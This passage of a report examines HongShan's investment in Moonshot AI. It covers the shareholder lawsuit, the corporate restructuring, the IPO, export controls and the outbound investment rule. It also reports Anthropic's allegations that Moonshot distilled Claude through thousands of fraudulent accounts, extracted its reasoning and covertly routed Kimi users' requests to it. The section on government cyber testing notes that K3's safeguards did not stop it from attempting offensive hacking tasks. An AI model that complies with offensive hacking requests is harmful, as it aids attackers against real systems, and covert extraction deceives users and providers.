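Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, resigned as a Recurrent director in 2022. The lawyers also say that she received a large holding in Moonshot and that this was deliberately hidden from Recurrent's shareholders. Recurrent and its investors are considering a separate case against her in the Cayman Islands.

Yang denies wrongdoing. According to Chinese media, he wrote on WeChat in 2024 that Recurrent's board members had agreed to the creation of Moonshot, and that Zhang Yutong's pay reflected her professional ability. A lawyer representing Yang, Zhang Yutao and Moonshot said that year that the case had no legal or factual basis. A person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today (2026) that the investors had not believed in Moonshot at first and now wanted its shares. Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, who represents the claimants, told the newspaper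 that he mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and did not care about the shares. His statement is hard to reconcile with a claim worth more than $700 million, although he is only one of the people behind it.

HongShan has interests on both sides. If it still holds its Recurrent stake, it would share indirectly in anything Recurrent wins. Its loss as a Moonshot shareholder would probably be small. If Yang and his colleagues paid the compensation from their own shares, HongShan's percentage would not change. If Moonshot issued new shares instead, every holder's stake would shrink by about 2.3%, so a 2% stake would become about 1.95%.

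A delay to the listing could cost more. Reuters' sources did not expect the dispute to stop the listing, but one said it could raise questions about governance and ownership and complicate the process. The two sides were discussing a settlement in October, but the sources did not know whether one was close.

### Winding up the Cayman company

Moonshot's early investors bought shares in a Cayman Islands holding company that controlled the business in Beijing. Chinese start-ups have used this arrangement, often called a red-chip structure, for decades because it makes it easier to raise dollars from foreign funds and list abroad. HongShan's first shares were probably in the Cayman company, but no public document confirms this.

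In 2026 Chinese regulators began pressing companies to list through a mainland company instead. Moonshot first sought a waiver, according to The Next Web, and was still undecided in April. In May it told shareholders by email that it would begin dismantling the structure, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal described the plan in more detail on 13 November. TMTPost's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) ("With Kimi valued at $50 billion, why is Moonshot in a hurry to dismantle its offshore structure?") summarises the report. Under the plan, the Cayman company would stop operating and Moonshot would buy back early investors' shares. The investors would then put the money into the main operating company in China.

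If both steps use the same price, an investor with 1% of the Cayman company should end up with 1% of the Chinese one. But Moonshot would have difficulty paying for the Cayman shares at current prices. Alibaba's February 2024 shares alone would now be about 21% of Moonshot, worth more than $7 billion at the July valuation, which is twice what Moonshot raised that month. Moonshot would have to circulate the money in stages or agree a much lower price with its investors, and neither the price nor the timetable is public.

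HongShan is supposed to put the money from the buyback straight back into Moonshot, but it could still owe tax on the gain. TMTPost lists tax among the main difficulties, along with the price at which investors re-enter and how a dollar fund will later get its money out of China. The Journal reported that investors may keep the option of dollar transactions through entities outside the mainland, which would make it easier to get the money out.

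Moonshot turned its Beijing business into a joint-stock company on 29 July, according to Phoenix Technology (2026), a usual step before a listing. The registered capital then rose from 2.24 million to 11.58 million yuan in September. Moonshot may have issued new shares to investors moving over from the Cayman company, or it may have converted reserves into capital, which would leave each shareholder's percentage unchanged.

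### The Hong Kong listing

In July Moonshot asked its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing, which ChinaTechNews reported could come within six months. It filed confidentially at the start of September. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank among the banks working on the listing. A week later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that the company was also considering Shanghai, because it needed cash and Hong Kong had a long queue of applicants.

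By mid-November the expected date had moved to the first quarter of 2027, and Moonshot was considering raising up to $5 billion. It still needed regulatory approval.

HongShan could not sell its shares immediately after a listing. China's Company Law bars holders of shares issued before a public offering from transferring them for a year after the company lists. If Moonshot lists through its Beijing company in early 2027, HongShan could not sell its shares on the exchange until early 2028. To sell them in Hong Kong, it would also need them converted into shares that trade there, which requires a filing with China's securities regulator. HongShan might find a private buyer before the listing, but there is no public record of it selling any of its stake.

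The price could change a great deal in that time, as the price of Zhipu, already listed in Hong Kong, did after K3's release.

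## HongShan's AI strategy and the objections to funding Moonshot

HongShan is partly protected if Moonshot's valuation falls, because it also backed a direct rival. In March 2024, shortly after Moonshot's $1 billion round, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that HongShan had committed money to MiniMax, whose founders came from the computer-vision company SenseTime. *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets* (Zhang, 2024) reports that MiniMax's round was to raise at least $600 million at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion, about the same as Moonshot's. Alibaba led both rounds.

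### One founder or several bets

HongShan backed two of Yang's companies, the second before it had released a model. Those investments look like a bet on Yang himself, but the MiniMax commitment is harder to explain that way. MiniMax was also building ChatGPT-like services, and an investor who was sure of Yang would have had little reason to pay a similar price for his competitor. HongShan had no immediate comment on the deal when Bloomberg asked.

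Prices may explain both decisions. The angel round's paper return was so high that one such success could cover the total loss of more than 20 investments of the same size. At 2023 prices, HongShan could therefore back a founder it knew without being right very often. By early 2024 Moonshot's valuation was far higher, and each new dollar had much less room to grow. Buying into two rivals was then a way to own part of the winner without having to pick it. HongShan has not described its reasoning in these terms, so this is only an interpretation.

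MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*). MiniMax's shares fell after K3's launch in July, while Moonshot was raising money at a higher valuation. If HongShan still owned MiniMax shares, its gain on Moonshot partly offset its loss on MiniMax. Bloomberg's 2024 report did not include the amount HongShan invested in the MiniMax round, so it cannot be used to estimate what HongShan made from the listing.

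HongShan's older holdings included ByteDance, which develops its own models and chatbot, and DeepGlint, a facial-recognition company. HongShan had backed at least three Chinese companies that compete in large models, including ByteDance.

### The unspent $8.8 billion

HongShan had far more money than companies like Moonshot could absorb at the start. It raised $8.8 billion in 2022, then a record for the firm. Three years later it had invested only a quarter of that, two people with direct knowledge told The Information. The publication blamed a weak Chinese economy, tension with the United States and a shortage of good deals. Buying all of Moonshot's $60 million angel round would have used less than 1% of the $8.8 billion.

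Moonshot's 2026 rounds were large enough to make a difference, but no report names HongShan as an investor in them. Monolith, which a former HongShan partner co-founded, has added to its Moonshot investment several times, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026) ("Moonshot's backer raises another $500 million to bet heavily on Chinese AI").

HongShan's largest known purchases of recent years were consumer brands outside China. In 2025 it paid $1.1 billion for a majority of the audio equipment maker Marshall Group, about 18 times Moonshot's whole angel round. In December 2025 it bought a majority of Golden Goose, an Italian footwear brand, in a deal the Financial Times put at €2.5 billion. It also opened offices in Singapore, London and Tokyo. The brand purchases suited its history, since about 90% of its returns had come from consumer businesses, consumer technology and healthcare.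 Moonshot was a small part of HongShan's spending, though it may turn out to be one of its most profitable investments.

Investing in AI now helps firms like HongShan raise money. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that HongShan was in early talks with investors about a fund of at least $1.2 billion for young companies in AI, healthcare and consumer goods. It would be HongShan's first dollar fund since it left Sequoia. That same month, Monolith was seeking about $500 million to invest in Chinese AI. Both firms can cite their investments in Moonshot to potential investors.

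### Chips and capital

The American national security objection to funding Moonshot is that investors such as HongShan partly undid the effect of US export controls. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to slow China's progress in AI, but Constantin argues that it did not restrict capital. A company with enough money can hire researchers, rent whatever chips are available and survive years of losses. Moonshot still trained its flagship model on Nvidia hardware, and Western banks, now including Bank of America, are working on its listing.

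According to Bloomberg, the roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly uses through Alibaba are H200s, though Alibaba denies this. Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot could access Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. The US barred H200 exports to China until it opened a licensing route in early 2026, so the legality of such a cluster would depend on when and how the chips arrived. Access to these chips would not prove that Moonshot trained K3 on them.

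HongShan's money probably made little difference to whether Moonshot existed. Long-Z was also eager to invest in 2023 and would probably have welcomed a larger share. Almost all the money since has come in rounds led by others. The objection is stronger as a criticism of foreign capital in Chinese AI generally, because many investors acting alike can matter even if each one's effect is small.

### The distillation accusations

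Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which AI companies routinely do with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

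Anthropic said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It said the requests focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision, using software tools and controlling computers. In a later phase, Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

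A second accusation came in September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reviewed cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic now alleged more than 23 million exchanges, mostly with Claude Opus, through 5,380 accounts and proxy servers in Singapore and Japan. It also alleged that Moonshot had passed its own users' requests to Claude and then trained on the answers. If so, some Kimi users were unknowingly sending requests to an American company and receiving Claude's answers. Outsiders can partly check Kimi's abilities by running its released weights on computers that Moonshot does not control.

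Two days earlier, on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies described extraction from US AI models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) judged the accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba the most serious. Alibaba is Moonshot's largest known outside shareholder.

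Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind Anthropic's claims. The advisory supports those claims, but it may rest partly on the same evidence, because Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

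It is harder to establish how much distillation helped Kimi than whether it happened. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per exchange, 23 million exchanges would contain 115 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained K2. A small amount can still be valuable, because a company can use good answers to teach specific skills, or have the stronger model write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says tens of thousands of such tasks are enough to be useful. But Claude's answers would not have taught Moonshot how to build Mooncake or K3's attention design.

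Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security, an American policy forum, is closer to the official's view and argues that engineering alone did not account for China's apparent efficiency. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so Chinese progress is not evidence that export controls have failed.

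Moonshot and the other two companies had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the American accusations in the spring, saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. But in September, China's internet regulator opened an investigation into Anthropic's claims about Moonshot and similar claims about DeepSeek. Observers saw this as a cooperative gesture before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that month.

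None of these accusations appears to involve HongShan. Its first investment also came before 2024, when the agencies say the extraction began.

### American money and the outbound investment rule

North American institutions kept investing in HongShan after Sequoia announced the split. In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the California public pension fund CalPERS and the University of Washington's investment arm had become new investors. Two existing investors, the University of California's regents and Canada's CPP Investment Board, had committed more. It is not known which of HongShan's funds bought the Moonshot shares, so it is unclear whether these institutions owned part of the company.

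In October 2023 the House select committee on China asked Sequoia for details of its own and HongShan's AI investments, and how many of HongShan's investors were American. Committee members argued that Sequoia's split from HongShan would not stop American money from reaching Chinese technology. They also expected HongShan to drop the national security screening that Sequoia had created for its investments.

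The US Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers investments by Americans in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or certain AI systems. For AI, it bans some investments and requires investors to report others, depending on the system's purpose and how much computation its developer used to train it. The general threshold for a ban is 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold for a report is 10²³.

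Kimi's models fall near the higher threshold. By a common estimate, the number of operations used in training is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For K2 this gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to require a report but not to trigger the general ban. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the higher threshold with about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than K2 used. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train K3, but K3 very probably crossed that threshold.

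Moonshot's 2023 and February 2024 rounds came before the rule, so it did not apply to them. The rule also has exceptions that HongShan's American investors could use. An American institution may invest in a foreign fund if it commits no more than $2 million, or if it has a binding assurance that the fund will not use the institution's money for covered deals. Binding commitments made before 2025 are also exempt, even if the fund draws the money later. American money committed to HongShan in 2022 could therefore legally have gone into Moonshot in 2026, although there is no evidence that it did.

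Shares already trading on a stock exchange are exempt too, so an American fund could buy Moonshot shares after a Hong Kong listing. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law and extended it to high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The rule has narrowed but not closed the gap that Constantin describes.

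### Safety and the release of weights

Another objection is to the release of model weights, and it would apply whatever country Moonshot came from. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Anyone can then copy the model and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and they can often reverse the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

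Before Moonshot released K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used two kinds of task to test how much the model could help a hacker (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In ExploitBench, the model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The second task is to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The evaluators gave K3 initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

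| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Well above K3 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | Not given in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of the best earlier open-weight model. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Because K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even at 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have roughly a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

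The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, so the comparison measured maximum ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

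The two institutes published these results on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights three days later. Defenders can use the time between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones to prepare. Before K3, AISI had estimated this delay at four to seven months for the leading open models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

When CAISI tested K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. CAISI described the model as highly censored in Chinese, about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It also found K2 Thinking less capable than the leading American models. K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test, while Moonshot had reported 71.3%. Differences in how the two organisations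 ran the test could account for much of that gap.

There is no published evidence that HongShan influenced or tried to influence Moonshot's safety work or its decisions to release weights. Early investors sometimes have a board seat or a veto over major decisions, but HongShan's rights are unknown. By the time Moonshot released K2, Alibaba had a much larger known stake.

### American companies that built on Kimi

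AISI also takes the benefits of openness seriously. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change. Researchers can examine it in ways they can't examine a closed model.

American companies have used Kimi for these reasons. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on K2.5 in March 2026, and Thinking Machines Lab used K2.5 in developing its Inkling model. Cognition used K3 for its coding agent, Devin. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, worked with the hosting company Fireworks AI to train K3 further for legal work. Nvidia offers K3 in its model catalogue, with a notice that developers need to test any system they build with it.

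These uses complicate the claim that funding Moonshot mainly helped China. American companies got a strong model without paying for its initial training, and those that ran it themselves did not have to share their data with Moonshot. K3's stricter licence reduces the benefit for large hosting companies. Using Kimi has also brought political scrutiny. From April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security pressed Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and the delivery company DoorDash to explain their use of it.
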